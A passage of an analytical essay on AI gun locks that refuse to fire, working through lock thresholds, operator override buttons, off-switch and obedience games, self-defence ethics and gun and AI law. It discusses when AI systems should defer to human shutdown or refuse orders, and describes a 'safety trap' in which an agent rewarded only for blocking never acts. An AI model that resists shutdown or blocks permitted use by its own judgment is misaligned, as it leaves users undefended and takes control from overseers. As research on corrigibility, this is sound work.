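$V$ should also include only the deaths the lock would prevent. In the El Paso scenario, the gunman turns to a knife once his rifle locks. If a lock prevented only half of five expected deaths, the threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.09. The formula depends on accurate probabilities from the software. If the software assigns a probability of 0.3 to scenes in which only 3 percent of the shooters are attackers, it will lock far too often.

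### Ten million firings

Suppose gun owners fire 10 million times in a year and 100 of those firings are wrongful. Suppose also that the software detects 95 percent of the wrongful ones and mistakenly locks on 1 percent of the rest. It would then lock correctly 95 times and mistakenly about 100,000 times, so only about one lock in a thousand would stop an attacker. That is far below even the 0.05 threshold, which seems to show that the gun should never lock.

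However, the threshold is based on a $D$ of 0.25, and most of the false lock-outs happen at shooting ranges, where $D$ is close to zero. Nobody dies when a target shooter's gun locks, but he has to wait or try again. Someone who fires a hundred rounds per visit would see about one false lock each time, so he may get annoyed and buy a different gun.

Only errors among firings at people matter. If there are 10,000 of these, including all 100 wrongful ones, the same error rates give 95 correct lock-outs and 99 false ones, so the shooter is an attacker in 49 percent of alarms. At a $D$ of 0.25, the false lock-outs cause about 25 deaths. The correct ones save 95 lives if each attacker would have killed one person, or 475 if each would have killed five. On these numbers the lock is worth having, although a designer who gave deaths from false lock-outs a weight of 4 and expected one death per attack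 would still narrowly reject it.

The weakest assumption is the 1 percent false-positive rate. Software should easily clear a man shooting at a paper target, but a defender in a car park looks much like an attacker. If the false-positive rate among firings at people rose to about 4 percent, the lock would cause as many deaths as it prevented when $V$ is 1. When $V$ is 5, the break-even rate is about 19 percent.

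An overall error rate would hide this almost completely. In the example, lawful firings at people make up about one in a thousand of all lawful firings, so a gun that locked out every defender would raise the overall false-positive rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy on lawful shots for a gun that never worked in self-defence. Field error rates, even for the easier task of spotting a gun, are useful here only if they were measured in scenes like the car park.

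### Letting the operator cancel the lock

One way to rescue locked-out defenders is to give the operator a button that cancels the lock. Suppose a lawful user presses it with probability $g$ and a wrongful user with probability $b$. Compared with a lock that nobody can cancel, the button saves $(1-p)Dg$ lives on average and costs $pVb$. It helps only when

$$(1-p)Dg > pVb.$$

When $p$ is 0.1, $V$ is 5 and $D$ is 0.25, there is good reason for the gun to lock. If 90 percent of defenders press the button in this case, the button saves lives as long as fewer than about 40 percent of attackers press it too. But an attacker who has planned a shooting will know about the button, so $b$ is probably close to 1. The defender may be less prepared, because he didn't know he would need his gun.

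If attackers are at least as likely as defenders to press the button, the button can satisfy the inequality only when $p$ is below the original threshold, where the gun should not have locked anyway. An overrule that the attacker can use therefore defeats the lock, and whenever the button seems to help, leaving the gun unlocked would do at least as well.

The button makes more sense when the wrongful use is a mistake. Al-Ali's panicking soldier would presumably lower his rifle once he understood that he had aimed at a child, so $b$ is small for people like him.

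Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled a similar choice in cars, where a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The car's computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel, or temporarily ignore the driver's steering. They call stiffening the wheel "soft protection" because the driver can still overpower it, and ignoring his steering "hard protection" because he can't.

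Hard protection prevents the crash if the computer detects the lane change and correctly judges it unsafe. If it does each of these 95 percent of the time, and the two checks fail independently, it prevents about 90 percent of crashes. Soft protection also requires the driver to give way. If 80 percent of drivers do, it prevents about 72 percent. These percentages are illustrative; Inagaki and Sheridan give only the formulas. Hard protection is always at least as good at preventing crashes, and all three responses are equally likely to be triggered by mistake. But a mistake matters more under hard protection because the driver loses the chance to change lanes, whereas a driver can ignore a false warning or push through a stiff wheel.

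Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the human should not always have final authority. They also report simulator experiments in which drivers accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change they wanted to make. The computer never made an error in those experiments, so the drivers were not reacting to false alarms.

They point out that a computer can reduce false alarms by waiting until the last moment, when it has more information. A later warning gives the driver less time to react. A rifle that waited until the trigger moved would have the best evidence available, but a defender would then discover the lock only when he needed to fire, and he might not have time to press a button.

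*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general rule that a user may cancel a machine's refusal if it is meant to protect him, because he can accept the risk for himself, but not if it is meant to protect other people, who haven't agreed to the risk. This rule would keep the attacker's rifle locked. It would also lock the defender's rifle, because firing it would endanger the attacker and anyone standing behind him.

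Slavkovik and colleagues would also let a user cancel a refusal based on law or ethics if he understands the violation and accepts liability for it. Liability would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die that day. Murder is both illegal and unsafe for others, so one part of the rule would let the user cancel the refusal and the other would not. One of their suggested designs checks safety before law and ethics, which would presumably keep the weapon locked.

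### Should robots be obedient?

The threshold assumes that the designer has already decided what the machine should value. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that has to learn this from the orders it receives (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017). At each step a human gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the action's features and how much the human cares about each one. The human knows these preferences and the robot does not, but she sometimes gives an order that serves them badly.

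Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect to earn by choosing for itself, compared with following every order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward from the robot's choice} - \text{reward from the order}].$$

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because it can do better than the human's orders only by disobeying some of them.

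In Theorem 1, the best possible robot weights all the preferences the human might have by how well they explain her orders so far, then takes the action that is best for the weighted average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, and is zero only if it behaves exactly like a robot that always obeys. By Theorem 3, the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always gives the order that best serves her preferences. In this model, anyone who makes mistakes is therefore better off with a robot that sometimes refuses.

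Both theorems assume that the robot knows which features could matter to the human. Milli and colleagues dropped this assumption in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered. When they gave the robot extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, and it still did better than a robot that followed every order. When they left features out, the robot disobeyed too often and in some cases did worse than if it had followed every order.

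The robot follows an order only if some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. If the human's real reason depends on a feature missing from the robot's model, the robot may treat a sensible order as a mistake. Suppose a rifle's software models only the people in view and how likely a bullet is to hit each of them. A defender aims at a van because the gunman has just ducked behind it. The model doesn't include the hidden gunman, so no set of preferences would make the shot the best choice, and the software locks the rifle.

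Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless, but checked whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot that uses their preferred method of estimation should almost always follow a first order if its list of features is right. If it would have refused many of them, its list is probably incomplete, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were missing.

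The check would probably not help much on a gun. Almost all the early orders would be given at a shooting range, where the features that matter in a car park never come up. The software could match its owner's decisions on a thousand paper targets and still have no way to represent a man behind a van. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but until then they recommend designs that err on the side of obedience.

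### The off-switch game

A closely related model asks when a robot should let a human stop it. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount $U_a$ to a human. The robot doesn't know whether $U_a$ is positive or negative, but the human does. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which produces $U_a$.
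- It can switch itself off, which produces zero.
- It can tell the human what it intends to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a robot serving a rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

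The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car is fairly certain what it should do, and the toddler's choice would tell it almost nothing. When the robot's belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

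$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she reverses what the robot would have done. The first term grows when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices track the action's value more closely. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were flipped at random.

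If $\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}]$ is negative, the human is on average more likely to allow an action the worse it is, and waiting is never the best option. Likewise, if attackers press the rifle's cancel button more often than defenders do, its signal to the gun tends to be wrong.

### When the operator is the attacker

Milli and colleagues list a shared reward as the first assumption of their model. In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is likewise to maximise the human's utility. Both assumptions are reasonable for a household robot or for a soldier who might misidentify a child, because the operator would be glad to have the mistake prevented, whereas an attacker would not want to be stopped.

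If a rifle shared the attacker's goals, the theorems would require it to help him. He knows whom he wants to shoot and gives the command that achieves it, so he is rational by the definition in Theorem 3, and the best robot always obeys him. Refusing to fire could improve his results only if he were about to miss.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) come closer to the attacker's case in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat a human who makes mistakes as someone who might share the robot's goals or have exactly the opposite ones, in which case every gain for the human is a loss for the robot. They meant this as a model of irrationality, but the mathematics also fits a rational attacker who wants the shoppers dead.

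In their main theorem, the robot compares the same three options as before. For the rifle, acting means leaving the trigger free, switching off means locking it, and waiting means locking it but letting the operator cancel. With lives as the measure and the permanent lock as zero, the theorem gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{permanent lock} &= 0\\
\text{no lock} &= (1-p)D - pV\\
\text{lock with a cancel button} &= (1-p)Dg - pVb
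\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines give the threshold, and the first and third give the condition for the button. (Wängberg and colleagues' printed theorem has a wrong subscript in the third line, but their proof has the right one.) So the off-switch game can include an attacker, as long as the robot counts the shoppers' lives and not the attacker's wishes.

Later extensions mostly keep the common goal. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, let the game repeat, so an AI learns when to ask and a human learns when to check. Their guarantee that giving the AI more autonomy will not hurt the human holds only if the two have suitably linked incentives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command that the robot must neither block nor trigger by itself, but the robot's payoff still comes from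 the human's preferences.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* models a guide dog as a follower and its handler as a leader. The follower makes the final decision, so the leader can't force it to carry out a harmful command. But the model defines harm as harm to the leader, so a rifle that used this definition would stop a man from shooting himself but let him shoot other people.

The game also shows the risk of rewarding a machine only for blocking. The follower earns a point each time it prevents a harmful action and nothing for helping the leader reach the goal. It can therefore do well in a "safety trap", a set of situations where the leader can never reach the goal and the follower can block harmful commands forever. If the goal is reachable, optimal play avoids these traps because the follower loses a point whenever it blocks a harmless command. A rifle scored only on the attacks it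 stopped would face no such penalty, so it would score best by never firing.

### Giving the overrule to someone else

A police dispatcher or another third person would want the shoppers and any defender to survive, which is also the software's intended goal. If she can overrule the software, the two share a goal and the off-switch game applies again, with her as the human and the man with the rifle as part of the situation. She should be much less likely than the attacker to unlock the attacker's gun, but she might also be less likely than the defender to unlock the defender's, since she isn't there.

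The dispatcher's contribution depends on what she knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that neither the human nor the AI sees everything. It proves that if one side's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can make the decision alone. In this model, a dispatcher who sees only the rifle's own video would therefore be no use. She would need other information, such as emergency calls or a camera on the shop's roof. A real dispatcher might interpret the video better than the software does, but the model leaves this out by assuming that both sides reason perfectly.

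Always asking the human can be a mistake when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI has code for deleting files, written for either an old or a new operating system. The AI knows which kind of code it has, but only the human knows which system the computer runs. New code would crash an old computer, which scores −5, while old code on a new computer would fail without crashing it, which scores −1. A successful deletion scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If all four combinations are equally likely and the AI always asks, the best average score is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

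Asking the human to approve the old code doesn't help, because she can't see which code she is approving. On the old system she has to refuse everything, since the code might crash the computer. Likewise, a dispatcher who is asked to unlock a rifle without seeing the video might refuse requests that the AI could safely have granted. The AI could send her its observations, but she would need time to look at them.

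Garber and colleagues assume that the human's answer costs nothing, and for a defender under fire that is plainly false. Let $s(t)$ be the share of his chance of being saved that remains after $t$ seconds. The dispatcher's overrule then helps only when

$$(1-p)Dg\,s(t) > pVb.$$

Suppose again that $p$ is 0.1, $V$ is 5 and $D$ is 0.25. Suppose also that the dispatcher unlocks 90 percent of defenders' guns and only 5 percent of attackers', and that the defender's remaining chance halves every five seconds. An immediate answer would save about 0.20 lives per locked gun and lose 0.025. An answer after five seconds would save about 0.10, and after about fifteen seconds the lives saved would no longer exceed the lives lost. With a longer delay, a permanent lock would do better than this accurate but slow dispatcher.

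The calculation assumes the attacker loses nothing by waiting. This is realistic if he can request an unlock while sitting in his car, before anyone has seen him, and the defender can't request one until the shooting has started. Designers could reverse the default and leave the gun working until the dispatcher locks it. The defender would then lose no time, but the attacker could shoot during the fifteen seconds the dispatcher takes to decide.

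## Moral and legal arguments over blocking a person's weapon

The threshold formula in the previous section included a weight, $w$, for designers who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Whether a false lock-out causes a death or only fails to prevent one is a moral question, and the answer may depend on whose gun has locked. In one case, the man in the supermarket car park is a mass shooter. In another, a woman whose partner has beaten her for years keeps a pistol by the bed, and one night he comes up the stairs shouting that he will kill her. He is unarmed but much stronger than she is. The pistol's camera shows an armed person aiming at an unarmed one in the home they share.

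### Defence of others

Most people think a shopper with a gun may shoot a mass shooter to save strangers. In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the attacker will violate his victims' right not to be killed unless someone stops him, so he has no right that they spare him, and a bystander may act for them. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan argued instead that someone who is morally responsible for a wrongful threat loses his claim against the harm necessary to stop it.

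On either view, if the shopper may shoot the man, she may also lock his rifle. Defenders should use the least harmful means that will work, and locking the rifle harms him less than shooting him.

Thomson and McMahan disagree about attackers who are not at fault. Suppose someone has secretly drugged the man and he believes the shoppers are monsters. Thomson holds that the shoppers may kill him, while McMahan denies that he is liable to be killed, because he is not responsible for the threat. A lock on the weapon avoids this dispute because it stops the man without killing him. He never had a right to shoot the shoppers, so he has little to complain about even though he is blameless. This is probably the best moral argument for locks over armed guards.

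In the bedroom example, the partner has lost his claim because he is the attacker. The woman also threatens him, but she is justified, so she keeps her claim in full. Defence of others therefore supports locking only his gun, and anyone who knowingly locked hers would be helping him.

A neighbour who walked in and grabbed her arm by mistake might be excused, because he made one error using the best evidence he could get in the moment. The maker could also say that it locked her pistol by mistake, but it sells thousands of pistols knowing that some will lock on people like her, so it needs to justify the whole policy and not just the one error.

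### Killing and letting die

A lock-out injures no one directly. This matters if duties not to injure people are stronger than duties to help them, as Philippa Foot argued in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). If a false lock-out merely fails to help the woman, her death should count about the same as the death of a shopper whom the lock failed to save, so $w$ should be close to 1.

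McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) suggests otherwise. In one of his examples, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. The enemy surely killed the jumper, even without touching him. If the firefighter instead moves the net to catch two other people, he seems only to let the jumper die. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the aid and whether the aid was already working.

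The pistol's maker resembles the firefighter in having supplied the protection that it takes away. But it sold the pistol, which now belongs to the woman, so locking it is more like the enemy's act, although without his malice. Her objection to the lock is weaker if she knew when she bought the pistol that it might refuse to fire, and could have bought an ordinary one instead. If the law allowed only locking pistols, her agreement would mean very little.

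Matthew Hanser argued in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that preventing a rescue is a third category, neither killing nor letting die. That category describes a false lock-out well, but it doesn't give a value for $w$. The threshold for locking depends heavily on that value, so a designer has to take a side.

### Disarming a victim

Supporters of the lock can admit that it will disarm some victims but argue that it will save more people than it kills. They can add that it could reduce nearly everybody's risk of a violent death, because anyone might be in a supermarket when a gunman arrives and few people will ever need to fire in self-defence.

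The lock increases the woman's risk to protect shoppers she will never meet. She bought the pistol because she is much more likely than other people to need it. A reduction in average risk is a poor justification to give someone who can tell beforehand that the lock will make her less safe.

Airbags posed a similar problem for regulators. They saved many Americans in the 1990s but killed some children and small adults, so in 1997 the US road-safety regulator decided to allow on-off switches in the cars of people at special risk. A court that grants the woman a protection order could likewise authorise her to own a pistol without the lock. But many victims never go to court, and abusers sometimes apply for protection orders themselves. The case for exempting victims does not extend to the mass shooter, who would benefit if exemptions were easy to get.

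### Acting on intent

Criminal law does not punish thoughts. Under the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for US state laws, even an attempt requires a "substantial step" towards the crime. A rifle that locks because its software predicts a murder seems to intervene before the person has committed any crime.

However, a lock is not a punishment, and it takes nothing from a mass shooter that he had a right to. By the time he aims at a crowd, he has also taken the "substantial step" required for a criminal attempt. Kimberly Ferzan argued in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) that someone who culpably starts out on a serious crime may lose the right to complain about preventive restraint even before he attempts it. The objection to locking a weapon before a crime gets stronger the earlier the lock engages. If the software disabled a man's rifle at home because of something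 he had posted online, he would be unable to use it for hunting or self-defence, over a crime he might never commit.

Evidence of intent can also mislead. The woman may have told a friend that she wishes her partner were dead, and she may have bought the pistol the week after a beating. Software that reads her messages could mistake this for planning. It would then be most likely to lock her pistol when she was in the most danger.

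Courts sometimes disarm people before a crime. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that disarms people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. It held that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. The law requires that the person first get notice and a chance to take part in a hearing, which software cannot provide if it must decide within a second. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban probably would not cover a rifle that responds to where it is aimed, but it might cover one that relied on a personality profile.

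### Whose morality?

Florida once required people to retreat from their own homes, if they safely could, before using deadly force against someone who also lived there. In *Weiand v. State* (1999), the case of a woman who had shot her husband during a violent argument, the state's Supreme Court dropped the duty to leave the home, partly because abused women are often in particular danger when they try to leave. A pistol with software that enforced Florida law as of 1998 would have been out of date a year later. If nobody had updated it, it could have stopped a woman from firing in lawful self-defense, and she could have died.

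The usual reply is that every product reflects somebody's values and that almost everyone agrees mass murder is wrong. An elected legislature could also set the rule, as Congress did when it ordered new safeguards against impaired driving. This reply is good enough for the car park case, because no serious moral theory permits the attack and so blocking it imposes very little on anyone.

Reasonable people disagree about how long the woman must wait before she fires and whether she must try the window first. Juries normally settle such questions after hearing from witnesses. A lock imposes an answer before the shot, and she may be unable to appeal. This is a reason to confine locks to shots that almost everyone condemns, as Galliott and Scholz do with their list of protected objects. But such shots can be hard to identify, because a murder and a justified killing can involve the same gun,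 room and people.

### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a fully autonomous weapon commits a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has pressed states to keep people accountable. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to delegates at UN talks in Geneva, the group welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

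A gun that can only refuse to fire leaves less of a gap in responsibility. The mass shooter remains responsible for what he tried to do. If the woman's pistol locks and her partner kills her, he is a murderer. Her family would still want to know why the pistol failed, and the engineer who set the threshold, the company that sold the pistol and the officials who approved it could all blame each other. Arkin's two-person overrule would at least leave names in a log, but a pistol that locks keeps no record of who was responsible for the decision unless its maker designs it to.

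Locks might also make their users less careful. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong. It discusses software that recommends targets, but a similar habit could develop around a lock if a police officer came to treat a working trigger as permission to shoot. The officer would still be to blame for a bad shot, but the lock might make one more likely.

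### Surveillance

The software would need to know about the beatings and tonight's threats to tell the woman from an attacker. A camera that started when she picked up the pistol would miss nearly all of this. A microphone that was always on in the bedroom might catch it, but she would be monitored constantly. If her partner had access to the account, he could also listen to her or get an alert when she took the pistol out of its drawer.

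Engineers could process all the data inside the pistol and delete it at once. That would protect her privacy better, but it would delete the history that shows she is the victim and the evidence investigators would need to find out why the pistol had locked. The trade-off is easier in the car park. A recording that starts when a man raises a rifle in public reveals little about his private life, and his loss of privacy is minor compared with the danger to the shoppers. The recording may still be too short to show who started the shooting.

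### Who may cancel a refusal

Slavkovik and colleagues' rule from the previous section comes from a table that sorts refusals by reason. They discuss robots in general, so the examples in the right-hand column apply their reasons to guns.

| Reason for refusing | May the user cancel? | Example with a gun |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No | The magazine is empty |
| Obeying is unsafe for the user | Yes | The barrel may burst |
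| Obeying is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No | Someone is in the line of fire |
| Obeying is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | The gun is overheating |
| Obeying is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | A hunter is aiming at a protected bird |
| Obeying is inefficient | In an emergency | Another officer has a better shot |

The rows on danger to the user and danger to other people rest on the argument about consent in the previous section. Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate it with a surgeon who may think a risky approach is necessary when a medical robot refuses it. Their other example is workers near an industrial robot, who have no say over the risk its operator imposes on them.

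Slavkovik and colleagues treat refusals based on law or ethics differently because they see machines primarily as tools that extend a person's will. For example, a passenger who has to get to hospital could accept liability and force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The machine must justify its refusal, and the user must show authority to cancel it. When the refusal rests on law or ethics, they must also go through a structured dialogue, which would be impractical in a gunfight.

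If a single uncancellable reason is enough to keep a weapon locked, the mass shooter's rifle stays locked, as it should, because his shot is both illegal and dangerous to others. But almost any shot at a person is dangerous to others, even a lawful one, so the danger row alone determines the result in these cases and the law row makes no difference.

The table perversely gives a poacher more control over his gun than it gives the woman, who is about to die. Her shot may be lawful, but she cannot cancel the lock because the shot endangers her partner, who has not consented. A poacher alone in a forest can cancel his lock because his shot, though illegal, endangers no one else.

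A better rule would depend on whether the person in danger still has a claim against the harm. Her partner forfeited that claim by attacking her, so his consent is unnecessary, but a child asleep behind the bedroom wall still has it. This change corrects the moral reasoning, but the software must again work out who is attacking whom. The table also covers only the dangers of obeying, with no row for a refusal that leaves the user defenceless.

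Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about danger to the user himself. In the table, the user may cancel the refusal. Earlier in the paper, they say that the operator should have no choice when obeying would lead directly to serious harm, including harm to the user. The difference could determine whether a suicidal owner can unlock a gun.

### Self-defence and automatic devices

Under the Model Penal Code, a person may use deadly force if she believes it is immediately necessary to protect herself from death or serious injury, and she may defend others on similar terms. Many states also require the belief to be reasonable. A court would therefore judge the woman by what she could have known. If her partner was bluffing but she reasonably believed him, her shot could still be lawful. Software that somehow knew about the bluff would save his life by blocking the shot, without making her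 meaningfully less safe. A lock designed to follow the law could therefore allow a shot that a lock designed to prevent unnecessary deaths would block, even when the software has all the facts right.

The timing of a threat also complicates decisions about blocking a weapon. In *State v. Norman* (1989), the Supreme Court of North Carolina considered the case of a woman who had suffered years of extreme abuse and shot her husband while he slept. The court ruled that the jury did not have to consider self-defence because he posed no imminent threat. A rifle programmed with that rule would have stopped her from firing. Some critics of the ruling would call this a false lock-out because they think she had no safer way to survive.

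The law on defending others would rarely be an obstacle to locking an attacker's gun, because it governs the use of force against people and a lock uses none. The nearest precedents involve devices that did use force. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a thief. The court held them liable, on the principle that people may not do through a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person. By the same principle, a maker should be free to lock the mass shooter's rifle, because a bystander could lawfully grab it, but should have no more right than a bystander to disarm the woman.

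The US Constitution also limits governments' power to require gun locks. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a Washington, D.C. law that required people to keep guns at home disassembled or behind a trigger lock, because it prevented them from using the guns for immediate self-defence. A mandatory AI lock would differ because it would leave the gun usable most of the time. Its legality would probably depend on how often it wrongly blocked people who were defending themselves.

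### Liability for each kind of error

If the woman's pistol locks and her partner injures her, she could sue the maker for a defective design. The maker might argue that a looser lock would stop fewer attackers. It would have a harder time arguing that it had merely failed to rescue her, because its lock prevented her from defending herself. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran into a California bar to get help for someone in danger across the street. The bartender would neither call the police nor let him use the phone, and a gunman killed the person in danger. An appeal court ruled that the victim's son could take his claim to trial. The bartender had no general duty to help, but he could be liable for preventing somebody else from helping.

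The shoppers' families would have a harder time suing the gun maker if the system failed to block the shooter's weapon. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) blocks most lawsuits against American gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Its exception for defective designs doesn't apply when the shot was a deliberate crime. Another exception covers makers that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children who died at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on that exception in their case against Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. If a maker advertised that its rifle couldn't be used in a massacre, the shoppers' families might be able to sue under the same exception.

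An American maker would therefore face more legal risk from false lock-outs than from missed interventions. It could reduce that risk by setting a high threshold for intervening, which has the same effect as choosing a large $w$, whether or not that saves the most lives. The balance may be different in Europe, where the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers software and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. Injured bystanders can also claim, so a maker could be sued for either kind of error. No gun yet has a system for inferring its user's purpose, so no court has had to decide what would count as a defect in one.

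### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The Act might not apply to a gun lock. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) explains that it excludes military uses. Civilian firearms are not on the Act's list of products whose safety components can count as high-risk, so a lock would have to qualify another way, perhaps through its use by the police.

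If it did qualify, the human overseer required by Article 14 would not have to be the person holding the gun, so a mass shooter would not automatically have a right to cancel the lock. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system assigns oversight to people with suitable training and authority, so a police force could choose a supervisor. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and letting a mass shooter cancel the lock would defeat that aim.

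The woman has no supervisor, and the Act would not require her to appoint one, because its duties for users exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. In practice, the maker would have to arrange any oversight, which would mean relying on the remote dispatcher again, with her delays. It is also unclear what a "safe state" means for a gun, since locking it is safer for the shoppers but less safe for the woman. Article 14 has no rule for choosing between them.

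### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving that phrase ambiguous. On a broad reading, a rifle that blocks a soldier's shot removes some of his judgment over force.

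But the directive already requires certain weapons to stop themselves. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within a time and area that fit its commander's and operator's intentions must break off or ask the operator for further input. Galliott and Scholz's bomb, which aborts when it detects an unexpected red cross, fits this rule fairly well, because the crew presumably never meant to hit a hospital. A rifle that stops a soldier from committing a massacre does not fit, because it acts against the soldier's intentions.

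Soldiers must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. If those functions included the lock, a soldier planning a massacre could turn it off first. The department could allow only commanders to turn off the lock, and the text doesn't obviously forbid this. The text also requires protection against tampering.

Much of the directive deals with weapons attacking something that nobody meant them to attack. Its stated purpose includes minimising failures that could lead to such "unintended engagements". A rifle that wrongly blocks a soldier's shot does not cause one, so this failure would come only under more general requirements, such as that weapons work as expected in realistic tests. A rifle whose only automated function is to block shots would probably count as semi-autonomous at most, because the soldier still picks the target. Semi-autonomous weapons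 do not need the special senior approval that autonomous ones do.

These rules may already be changing. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report, states that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revised targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person can veto the machine in such a system, unlike a self-locking rifle, which blocks its user.

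### The UN talks

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. They were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes their description, under which such a weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and cause a death by doing so, without its human operator intervening.

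A self-locking rifle does not meet that description. It may identify a target, but a human selects and engages it. Even when a false lock-out leads to a death, the rifle has not engaged the victim, because someone else killed her.

The definition of an autonomous weapon could cover a lock on a weapon that was already autonomous. An earlier draft described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, but the experts changed this to parts "operating together". EJIL: Talk! argues that the new wording could include loosely connected sensors and software, which might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons. A separate program that watched an armed drone and vetoed some of its strikes might count as one of those parts. Requiring a review could delay the program's introduction but would not ban it.

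The principle of human control could matter more. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. A commander might claim that a weapon that refuses an order violates this principle. But campaigners want human control mainly because they fear that machines will kill people unlawfully, and a refusal kills no one by itself. A refusal that leaves soldiers or civilians undefended deserves the same scrutiny as any other failure, but not under a rule against machines that choose whom to kill. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate insisted that the references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

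Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. This wording would have been among the most useful for locks, because soldiers who depend on a weapon that can lock them out would want it to have all four qualities.

The agreement is not binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members decided only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Decisions need consensus, so any one of these countries could block a stronger text.

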